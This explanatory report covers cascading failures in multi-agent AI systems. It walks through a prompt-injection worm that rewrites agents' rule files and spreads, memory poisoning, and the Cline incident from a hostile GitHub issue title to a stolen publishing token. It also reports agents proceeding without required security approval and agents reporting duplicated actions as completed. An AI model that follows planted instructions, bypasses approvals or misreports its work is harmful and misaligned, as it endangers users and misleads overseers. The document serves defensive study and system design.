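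In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test, using a worm to attack OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents with more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent loads a file of standing rules, `AGENTS.md`, at the start of every session, and by default it can edit that file. The worm uses both messages and shared state. A message in a shared chat persuades an agent to add the attacker's steps to its rules. The steps stay in the file, and one of them makes the agent send the attack to others.

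Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials with five models. A trial succeeded only if the text entered the file, the attacker's task ran after a restart and the agent then passed the attack on in a new chat. The overall success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. The most effective version hid the instructions in an add-on from the platform's marketplace and succeeded 82% of the time. An infected agent could try each target up to three times, which raised the success rate for DeepSeek V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

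The researchers also followed chains of up to five hops. When agents shared a link or an add-on, the attack text stayed the same and the chains averaged 4.1 and 4.8 hops. When agents had to write out the text themselves, it weakened, for example from a coordinator's order to a colleague's suggestion, and the average fell to 3.0 hops. No agent removed the text from its own rules in any of 90 trials with five restarts each.

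The 63% is not an estimate for a typical company's agents. Every agent ran on the same physical machine with default settings, and the simulated chat had no people who might notice an odd request. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose best models resist planted instructions much better than their older ones did. But an adapted version of the attack worked in 57% of trials on a second platform, Hermes Agent, so the weakness isn't specific to OpenClaw.

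OpenClaw already includes a control that stops the worm. The table shows how often each stage succeeded on four of the models.

| Control | Text enters the rules file | Attacker's task runs | Agent passes the attack on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted shell commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the visible damage, but infected agents continued to spread the text. An operator who checked only for hostile commands would wrongly think the problem was solved. The sandbox runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards file changes when the session ends, so the attack can't survive a restart. It would also discard changes the owner wanted to keep, a drawback that Zhang and colleagues did not measure. Adding warnings to the agent's own rules was less effective. Even the strictest wording only reduced the attack's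 overall success rate from 65% to 37%.

Zhang and colleagues found 36 backup configurations and 14 active ones on GitHub, and none used either control. These 50 public files may not represent 40,000 installations, but they suggest that few owners change the defaults.

Zha and Wang report similar attacks on three other open-source frameworks, including one that crossed between frameworks over three hops. They have withheld the frameworks' names and detailed success rates while the maintainers fix the flaws, so nobody else can check the results yet. Their defence keeps the "untrusted" label on text after an agent stores it, much as FIDES labels data within a run. It also locks configuration files, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory and removes high-risk tools from an agent that has to read untrusted content. They prove that a worm can't complete the write, read and act sequence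 if software enforces these rules, though the proof holds only if the labels are correct.

### Memory that outlasts the session

A compromise can also spread from one run of an agent to the next. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference might leak every invoice from then on.

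The MemoryDojo benchmark follows one planted passage through 155 sequences of tasks, using five memory systems. The passage appears once, at the end of a tool result, and the attacker does nothing more. The benchmark distinguishes *persistence*, where a later session retrieves the original poisoned entry, from *propagation*, where later sessions create new poisoned entries or rewrite clean ones. Deleting the original entry may therefore leave copies behind.

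The benchmark also measures how many later tasks the attack affects. For a sequence $j$ with $T_j$ sessions and the planted passage in session $t_{0,j}$, let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted in session $t$ and 0 otherwise. The *task-level behavioural reach* is

$$\text{BRT} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{t > t_{0,j}} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j - t_{0,j})},$$

the share of all later tasks in which the attack took effect. It leaves out the session that contained the passage, so it counts only harm that came through memory. All five systems proved susceptible, to very different degrees. Tailoring the planted text to the memory system increased attack success by about 2% to 31%.

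In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored a planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. The memory's later effect depended on the task. In tests of the whole attack on several models, it changed the model's behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of related requests and caused a harmful action in 3.0% to 66.0%. On unrelated requests, neither figure exceeded 5%. An event-driven agent is more vulnerable because it does much the same job on every run, so most of its tasks are related to the last one.

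How memory enters the context also affects how vulnerable an agent is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that Hermes, which loads stored memory at the start of every session, was much more vulnerable than OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents, and poisoned memory pushed their answers towards the attacker's target 55% to 67% of the time. Entries from other agents or tools did more damage than entries from users.

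Some older reported success rates for attacks look too high. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that the rates reported for one influential attack, over 95% at planting memories and over 70% at changing behaviour on most datasets, relied largely on idealised conditions.

A model can also recognise an attack and still leave it in place. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 noticed a planted rule in a memory file, refused to follow it and warned the user, but left the user to decide whether to delete it, so the rule was still there for later sessions. GPT-5.2 never carried out one particular attack, but it moved the planted text to another file without recognising it as malicious. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to read Opus's warning, and the next agent to load the file may run on a weaker model.

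The refund shop could limit this risk by giving each customer a separate memory and not letting any run that has read an email change the general refund notes. The account agent would then learn less from experience, but a person could still add useful lessons after reviewing them.

### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the average number of new cases that each case causes. The same idea gives a rough, purely illustrative model for agents. If $k$ others read each compromised agent's output, and each reader is taken over with probability $q$, the average number of new cases is

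$$R = kq.$$

Suppose $k = 4$. With $q = 0.3$, $R$ is 1.2 and the number of new cases grows by 20% each round on average. Counting the first agent, the average total after ten rounds is about 32. With $q = 0.2$, $R$ is 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. The average total is then

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - R} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = 5.$$

A small improvement in resistance can therefore make a large difference near $R = 1$. Reducing the number of readers can too, since halving $k$ lowers $R$ as much as halving $q$. Even when $R$ is above 1, many outbreaks end early by chance. With $k = 4$ and $q = 0.3$, about 60% die out if each takeover is independent.

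A realistic $q$ is hard to choose. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. With four readers, those rates would give an $R$ of 0.02 to 0.34. Zhang and colleagues get an $R$ of 2.0 to 4.2 by assuming five contacts per round and using their own success rates. They project that the worm would eventually occupy at least 95% of 40,000 agents if owners cleaned 5% of infected agents each round, and 37% to 58% if owners cleaned half. They assume that agents mix evenly and are as easy to infect as those in the testbed, so the projection is more useful as a warning about slow clean-up than as a forecast.

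Real systems depart from $R = kq$ partly because takeovers are not independent. Many agents run the same model with the same prompt, so a text that works on one may work on all its copies. In GitInject, for example, each attack on GitHub succeeded in all five runs or in none. An average $q$ of 0.2 could therefore mean that the attack always works on one kind of agent and never on four others.

The number of readers per agent also varies widely. Most agents in a company might write to one or two others, while one writes to a channel that all of them read. That agent is the one most worth protecting, but the average number of readers would not reveal it.

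When a poisoned note stays in shared state, the chance that an agent will follow it at least once grows with each reading. An agent with a 2% chance of following the note on each reading has about a 45% chance of following it at least once if it reads the note every night for 30 nights ($1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$), assuming independent readings. Deleting the note after the first night would limit the risk to 2%.

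The number of cases is also a poor measure of harm, since one case at the end of a short chain can do more harm than 30 elsewhere. The refund pipeline has three agents in a row, so it can't have an epidemic, but a false claim could still reach the agent that can move money. $R$ doesn't help predict whether it will.

### The Cline incident

Shared state can carry a compromise to ordinary programs as well as to models. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that used code repositories to survive and spread between AI coding assistants. In the case of Cline, a popular open-source coding agent, the shared state was a build cache, and an ordinary release job read it.

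On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent that examined each new GitHub issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and could execute shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection* (2026), worked out how a stranger could get from there to Cline's release credentials:

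1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like a tool error and tells the agent to install a helper package. The package contains the attacker's code, which runs during installation, before the model can inspect it.
2. That code can't publish anything, because the triage job has no release credentials and limited access to the repository. It can, however, write to the cache that GitHub shares among a project's workflows. It fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries, then puts poisoned ones in their place.
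3. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly release job loads what it takes to be its usual software packages from the cache. The attacker's code now runs in a job that holds credentials for publishing Cline.
4. The attacker copies the credentials. Although they belong to the nightly job, they can also publish the version that ordinary users install.

Only the first step required manipulating a model. After that, conventional software ran as programmed, so even a perfectly resistant model in the release job would not have helped. Cline had limited the triage agent's direct permissions, but a compromise of the agent could still affect everything that later read the cache.

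Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company. After 39 days without a fix, Khan published the details on February 9. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

Cline's staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line tool. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working credentials, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

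On February 17, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the main Cline program was unchanged. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. The company found no unauthorised versions of its extensions for code editors.

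### What is known about the intruder

Khan demonstrated the first step on a copy of Cline's repository, using a personal API key. Claude ran the planted command in every attempt, even though Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Khan's text had the advantage of sitting inside the maintainers' own prompt and looking like a routine setup step. Khan did not attack the real repository, and inferred the route to the credentials from the workflow files and earlier work on cache poisoning.

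Somebody probably poisoned the real cache. Khan found unusual failures in the nightly release job between January 31 and February 3 that matched traces left by Cacheract, Khan's publicly available tool for demonstrating such attacks. Khan considers the triage agent the most obvious way in, but calls it "unclear" whether the intruder used it.

Later accounts differ in how certain they are. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Clinejection*, presents the unauthorised release as exploitation of the flaw that Khan reported. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that an unknown actor "reportedly" used the prompt injection. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. The public evidence establishes that an intruder used a valid npm token. It makes cache poisoning likely and a hostile issue title plausible, but it doesn't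 include the issue itself or a log of the agent following its instructions.

The number of victims is also uncertain. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* treats a download count as a count of computers. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the figure comes from the security company StepSecurity, which counted roughly 4,000 downloads in the eight hours. The number of computers could be lower, because automated build systems and security scanners also download packages and one person may install the same version several times, or higher, because a company can download a package once and distribute it to many computers.

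The tool normally had about 90,000 downloads a week, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. That is about 4,300 in an average eight hours, so the 4,000 downloads look like ordinary traffic. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. This confirms that some computers were affected, but it doesn't show how many.

### Controls that would have broken the chain

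Each link in the route that Khan described had a known remedy.

| Link | Control |
|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | Run it only for users with write access, which is the default |
| The agent could run shell commands | Allow only file reading and the few GitHub commands that triage needs |
| The release job loaded a cache that the triage job could change | Build releases without the shared cache |
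| Nightly credentials could publish the main version | Publish nightly versions under a separate name and account |
| Khan's private report went unanswered | Have someone monitor security reports |
| The exposed token survived the clean-up | Check that the old token itself no longer works |

Removing the agent's shell was a better choice than changing its prompt or restricting who could start it, because sorting issues doesn't require a shell. Cline's post-mortem says that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Keeping the issue's title out of the prompt would have been less reliable, because the agent still had to read the issue to sort it. Restricting who could start the agent would have stopped strangers, but giving them a quick first response was much of the agent's purpose.

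Building releases without the cache would have taken a few minutes longer each night. It would also have protected the credentials from any other compromised workflow, with or without an AI agent.

Cline's production release workflow required a maintainer's approval, but npm accepted a package from anyone with the token, so the intruder could bypass that approval. Cline has since replaced its permanent npm tokens with short-lived credentials that the GitHub release workflow obtains for each publication. This would have prevented the February 17 release, because a credential stolen two weeks earlier would have expired. Hostile code already running inside the release job could still publish a package before the credential expires, so Cline also needed to remove the shared cache from its release jobs, and it has done so.

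## How ordinary errors compound across steps and agents

Mistakes can spread between agents without any attacker. The account agent might misread a delivery note, for example, and tell the payments agent that the customer has returned the desk. Event-driven agents also repeat the same few steps thousands of times, so even a rare mistake will happen regularly.

### The compounding rule

Suppose a task has $n$ steps and an agent gets each one right with probability $p$. If the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that every step is right is

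$$P = p^n.$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p = 0.95$, independently of the other steps, then it would complete a task that needs all $n = 20$ steps to be right with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. It would fail at nearly two thirds of such tasks.

Now add a checker after each step that catches a share $c$ of the errors, and assume that the agent then corrects every error caught. The chance of getting a step right becomes

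$$p' = p + (1 - p)c.$$

If the checker catches 80% of errors, the success rate per step becomes $p' = 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.99$, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises to $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$.

Short chains have the same problem on a smaller scale. If each of the refund pipeline's three agents handles 98% of cases correctly, about 94% of refunds come out right. A shop with 200 requests a day would get about 12 wrong.

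Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule around to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be about 693. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, lets the agent complete a task ten times longer with the same chance of success.

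### Where the rule misleads

The rule is too pessimistic when agents fix their own mistakes. A coding agent that runs a test and sees it fail can fix the code, so one wrong step doesn't necessarily ruin the task. The rule is also too pessimistic when mistakes cluster in the same few cases. If 5% of customers write in a language that all the agents handle badly, and the agents handle everyone else's requests perfectly, then 95% of tasks succeed no matter how many steps there are.

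The rule is too optimistic when a mistake makes later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. In each turn, the model looked up one word's number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy over the whole task.

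To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. With an error-free history, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made on later turns. Larger models did better with long histories but not with histories full of errors.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Removing old answers from the context also helped models that didn't reason first. However, an agent that ignores its earlier mistakes may still use false information from another agent, because it has no other source.

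A checker may help less than expected for a related reason. The 82% figure assumes that it catches 80% of the agent's mistakes. If the checker is a copy of the same model and misreads the refund policy in the same way, it might catch only 20% of them. The chance of completing 20 steps would then be 44%, only slightly better than with no checker.

The benefit of a second checker also depends on whether it catches errors the first one misses. If two checkers each catch 80% of errors independently, together they miss 4%, and the chance of success rises from 82% to 96%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the chance of success stays at 82%, although the operator pays for two checkers.

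### Steps have become much more reliable

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the compounding rule, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

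Kwa and colleagues found that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. An operator who assumes 95% accuracy per step may therefore greatly underestimate a current model on routine work.

But adding numbers is much easier to specify than deciding whether a customer deserves a refund. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. As simple slips become rarer, a larger share of the remaining failures will probably come from vague instructions, missing information and poor hand-offs, which a more accurate model can't always fix.

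### What goes wrong in groups of agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 types of such failures by closely studying 150 traces, the step-by-step records of agents' runs. They then used a language model to label failures in 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the model was 94% accurate when Cemri and colleagues compared it with human experts.

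The catalogue has three groups:

- Design failures include agents that disobey the task's instructions, repeat finished steps or lose track of the conversation.
- Failures between agents include withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and not asking for clarification.
- Verification failures include stopping too early, not checking the result and approving a wrong one.

The most frequent failures are not necessarily the most damaging. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the catalogue to agents that carry out investigations, finds that repeated steps make up 15.7% of failures and incorrect verification 9.1%. But a repeated step may only waste time and money, while a wrong approval may remove the last chance to catch an error.

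Cemri and colleagues found that verifiers help but are "not a silver bullet". Adding a check that the result met the task's overall goal raised success by 15.6%. An agent can get every small step right and still produce something nobody asked for, such as a correctly calculated refund for a customer who wanted a replacement.

Operators may not notice these failures. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that erroneous runs often finish without any clear error signal, and that models asked to explain a failure could disagree about the cause.

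### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, agents work separately and software joins their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, a coordinator assigns work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* team, agents debate with each other. A *hybrid* team combines a coordinator with direct discussion between agents.

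The experiment covered 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks. All used the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so a team couldn't win simply by doing more work. The last column gives the relative change in success from the worst team design to the best.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
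| Common business tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis suited teams because agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages. The refund pipeline is closer to the Minecraft tasks, since nobody can pay a refund before finding the order.

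Teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average across all the tasks and team designs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews other work in which a single agent with the same tools often matched a team at much lower cost. It also describes evidence that debate can suppress a correct minority view.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' traces, not the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams failed at 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification no longer had a significant effect on performance by itself.

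Teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. But success rates barely differed, at 46.3% for centralised teams, 47.7% for decentralised teams and 46.6% for single agents. The extra work of coordinating seems to have offset most of the benefit. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44.

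Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This matched the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task on the two software benchmarks. The threshold is less certain, because the statistical effect it comes from is only suggestive after correcting for multiple tests. If the pattern holds, teams of agents will be worthwhile for fewer tasks as models improve. A company that can give each extra agent its own budget may get better results than the teams in the study did.

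No number of agents is reliably best. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of around eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent when building web applications, but this measures efficiency, not whether the applications worked.

Splitting the refund shop's work among three agents keeps the payment credential away from the agent that reads strangers' email, a benefit that accuracy tests don't measure. But it also adds two hand-offs where information can get lost.

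### How one false statement becomes a consensus

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked one false statement through teams of agents built with six common frameworks. They put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents came to repeat it or rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, even in teams with a designated reviewer.

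The notice was in the first agent's instructions, so the agent had good reason to believe it. The experiment therefore shows what happens after an agent accepts an error, but does not measure how often agents do so. Instructions can easily contain errors in real use too, for example if nobody updates a prompt after the refund policy changes.

Xie and colleagues model the spread by giving each agent $i$ a probability $s_i(t)$ of holding the false belief in round $t$:

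$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1 - s_i(t)\big)\Big[1 - \prod_{j}\big(1 - \beta\, s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

The first term covers agents that already hold the belief, a share $\delta$ of which drop it each round. The second covers agents that don't hold it. The product runs over every agent $j$ whose messages agent $i$ reads, and $\beta$ is the chance that a believer convinces a reader. A second believer therefore makes agent $i$ more likely to adopt the belief, even if it is only repeating the first.

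In the model fitted to the data, $\beta$ ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 depending on how the agents were connected, while $\delta$ never exceeded 0.025. This means agents picked up the false belief easily and almost never abandoned it.

In teams with a central coordinator, errors spread much further when they began with the coordinator than with a worker. In LangGraph, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of them. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%. A coordinator can therefore protect a team from its workers' mistakes.

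The false claim rarely affected the final result when the researchers sent it as a plain message, but it usually did when they presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix. They were imitating an attacker, but an old policy document that an agent quotes in good faith has the same authoritative tone.

The proposed defence is a program that intercepts messages between agents, splits them into single claims and compares each claim with a record of confirmed ones. Claims that agree with the record pass, and those that contradict it go back to the sender for rewriting. Depending on the setting, the program either labels the rest as uncertain or checks them against a knowledge base.

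| Protection | Runs with no false claim in the result | Runs with a usable, clean result | Tokens per usable, clean result | Time per usable, clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Claim checking, fast setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Claim checking, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Claim checking, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

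The strict setting used almost three times as many tokens as the fast one and gained five percentage points. With AGrail, an existing guardrail, 79% of results were clean but only 11% were both clean and usable, mostly because the guardrail stopped the work.

Checking for errors did little good when the program could not block claims. When the researchers removed its power to block but left it checking, only 3.1% of results were clean, compared with 2.2% with no protection at all. An overnight alert would help about as little if nobody acted on it until morning.

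The defence also needs accurate information to check claims against. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base for their tests, but a shop's records may be incomplete or contain the same error.

### How "must" becomes "maybe"

A message can also cause harm without containing a false statement. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a firm requirement when one agent summarises it for another. In their example, a company wants to send a document to an outside recipient before a deadline. A reviewer correctly notes that the required security approval is missing. The hand-off mentions this but calls the approval a formality that shouldn't delay anything, and the next agent asks to send the document.

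The study ran 1,296 such episodes on invented office tasks and varied how information passed from the reviewer to the agent that acted on it. The reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle in every episode, so any later failure came from the hand-off or the acting agent.

| Type of hand-off | Requirement lost its force | Agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
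| Summary that kept the original fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Requirement fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated statements that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several summaries in a row | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Leaving the approval for a later agent caused the largest number of forbidden actions, although repeated summaries damaged more requirements. An agent given a vague summary may still act cautiously, but a note that someone else will handle the approval gives it a reason to proceed.

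*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loss. An agent may have two plausible explanations but must pass on a single answer, which the next agent treats as settled. In the refund pipeline, "probably the lamp, but the customer may mean the desk" could become `item: lamp`.

Sun and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on the same set of damaged hand-offs. Without a repair, the next agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The first restored four pieces of information: that work must stop, what is missing, who can provide it and what to do meanwhile. This reduced forbidden actions to zero. The instruction to stop mattered most. When the researchers restored everything except that instruction, the agent still chose a forbidden action 7.0% of the time.

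The second repair told the agent to check for authorisation before acting, but did not change the hand-off. This reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the hand-offs still stated the requirement too weakly or left it out. The next agent to read the same hand-off might not make the check.

These percentages don't show how often requirements weaken in ordinary use, because the researchers chose types of hand-off that were likely to cause trouble and told the receiving agent to treat the hand-off as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats alone. The repairs are still practical. For example, the refund shop could put "do not pay until the warehouse confirms the return" in a separate field that each agent's software copies unchanged, so that no model rephrases it.

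### Choosing a check

The easiest check is to ask the same model to review its work, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Rereading the same context gives the model little basis for a different conclusion. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, telling models to verify their answers did not fully stop earlier mistakes from causing new ones, and majority voting among several answers helped only slightly. In Xie and colleagues' tests, agents that reviewed their own messages caught few false claims presented as company policy.

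A separate model can do better if it has a narrow question and the right information. Sun and colleagues asked five models to judge whether a requirement was still presented as binding in each hand-off, without telling them how the hand-offs had been produced. By majority vote, the models flagged 90.5% of the altered or only partly repaired hand-offs and 1.6% of the intact ones. Leaving out any one model barely changed the gap between these rates. The models agreed so often that an operator might get most of the benefit from using just one.

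Using a different model may help avoid shared blind spots, but doesn't guarantee it. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed-model teams on web research. With a coordinator, the mixed teams did an average of 12.6 percentage points worse than teams using only the stronger model, but without one they did 2 points better. The study compared whole teams, so it doesn't directly measure how well one model checks another. Agents may also ignore good advice. *Ask Your Advisor* tested agents that could consult a stronger model. When outside software decided when to consult it, many of the failures on software tasks involved ignored advice.

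A deterministic test, ordinary code that gives the same result for the same input, doesn't share a model's misreadings. It can compare a refund with the price on the receipt, regardless of what the account agent concluded. The test can still be wrong if its author misunderstood the policy or the record is inaccurate, but an engineer can find the error and fix it for every later case.

Such tests depend on records that preserve the right details. In the simulated mining settlement, Marsden and colleagues had a rule-based tribunal decide who or what had caused tunnels to collapse. In one version, a new warning about a tunnel did not record the reading it had replaced, so the tribunal couldn't tell a sudden change from a long-standing problem. It blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 sabotage cases. When the researchers made each warning keep the earlier reading, the number fell to 4, even though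 the agents' reasoning stayed the same.

In the refund pipeline, code can check that the order belongs to the customer, that the item qualifies and that the amount doesn't exceed the price paid. A model can compare the customer's email with the proposed refund and look for a mismatch, which code can't easily do. If the lamp and the desk both qualify but the customer asked only about the lamp, a £400 refund for the desk would pass all three code checks.

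## How queues, retries and feedback loops enlarge a fault

If the payments agent wrongly refunds a desk, the shop loses £400. If the software that carries messages between agents delivers the same request again, the shop may lose another £400, even though no agent has made a new mistake. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its guide to running large services, defines a cascading failure as one that "grows over time as a result of positive feedback". In its basic example, one server fails from overload, the others take on its work, and the extra load makes them fail too.

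OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, included cascading failures in its top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. Tenable (2025) summarises the category as a single error or false signal that spreads from one agent through linked agents and does more damage as it goes. One example is Sotiropoulos's false cyberattack alert, which leads defence agents to shut down a healthy network. A pipeline of agents can suffer both from load, the main subject of Google's chapter, and from false information, the main concern of OWASP's category. Most of the evidence on load comes from systems without language models.

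### Acting twice on one event

Many queues guarantee that each message is delivered at least once. A worker takes a message, does the job and sends an acknowledgement, and the queue then deletes the message. If the worker crashes after paying a refund but before acknowledging the message, the queue gives the message to another worker, which can pay the refund again. Deleting messages before the work starts would avoid these duplicates, but a worker that crashed before finishing a job would lose it.

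An agent faces similar uncertainty when a tool call times out. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. When an action had taken effect but the reply was lost, six leading models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked the records before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

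Checking helped much less when the first request was slow and took effect after the agent had checked. The leading models then duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the duplication rate was 74%, and it hardly varied between most models because the agent saw only a normal success message. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

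Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of slow requests. Suppose a payment request times out and the agent finds no payment on record. The request may have been lost, so that the agent has to send it again, or it may still be on its way, so that the agent will pay twice if it resends. The agent sees the same evidence in both cases. Waiting solves this only if the operator knows the longest possible delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

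The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the caller attaches to a request. The service carries out the first request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li changed the services so that every non-repeatable action accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with slow requests, none of the 432 repeats that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In two other repeats, the agent made up a new key, and both caused duplicates.

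These tests repeated requests within a single run. When a queue redelivers the event itself, a new run starts and the model writes a new request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes its key as

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{action type},\ \text{payload},\ \text{time bucket}),$$

where a hash is a short code that changes if any of the input changes. This works when software resends a saved request within the same period. But if the first run writes "lamp arrived broken" in the payload and the second writes "customer reports damaged lamp", the keys differ and the payment provider treats them as separate refunds. A repeat that falls into the next time bucket also gets a new key.

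The shop's code should therefore create the key from facts that the model can't reword. A key made from the order and item would work if both runs select the lamp, but after a vague email one run might select the lamp and the other the desk. A key made from the email event's identifier would be the same in both runs. Li's billing service, which follows the payment company Stripe's rules, rejects a repeated key with different details, so the second refund would fail. The event identifier doesn't help if the customer sends two emails about the same lamp, so the code also needs to check whether the shop has already refunded it. Two refunds requested in one email would need two keys, or a person to handle them.

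### How retries multiply

Suppose the queue delivers a failing event up to four times, the agent calls the payment tool up to four times per run, and the tool's code makes up to four attempts at each call. If the payment provider is down, one email can cause

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$$

requests. Google gives the same figure for a web page, a front-end server and a back-end server that each retry three times after the first attempt.

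In normal conditions, these retries cost almost nothing, which makes the danger easy to miss. If each request fails independently with probability $f$, the expected number of requests per event is

$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots + f^{63} = \frac{1 - f^{64}}{1 - f}.$$

Retries add the most traffic when the provider is least able to handle it. With a 10% failure rate, the provider receives an average of about 1.1 requests for each original request. The average rises to 2 at a 50% failure rate, about 10 at 90%, and 64 in a complete outage.

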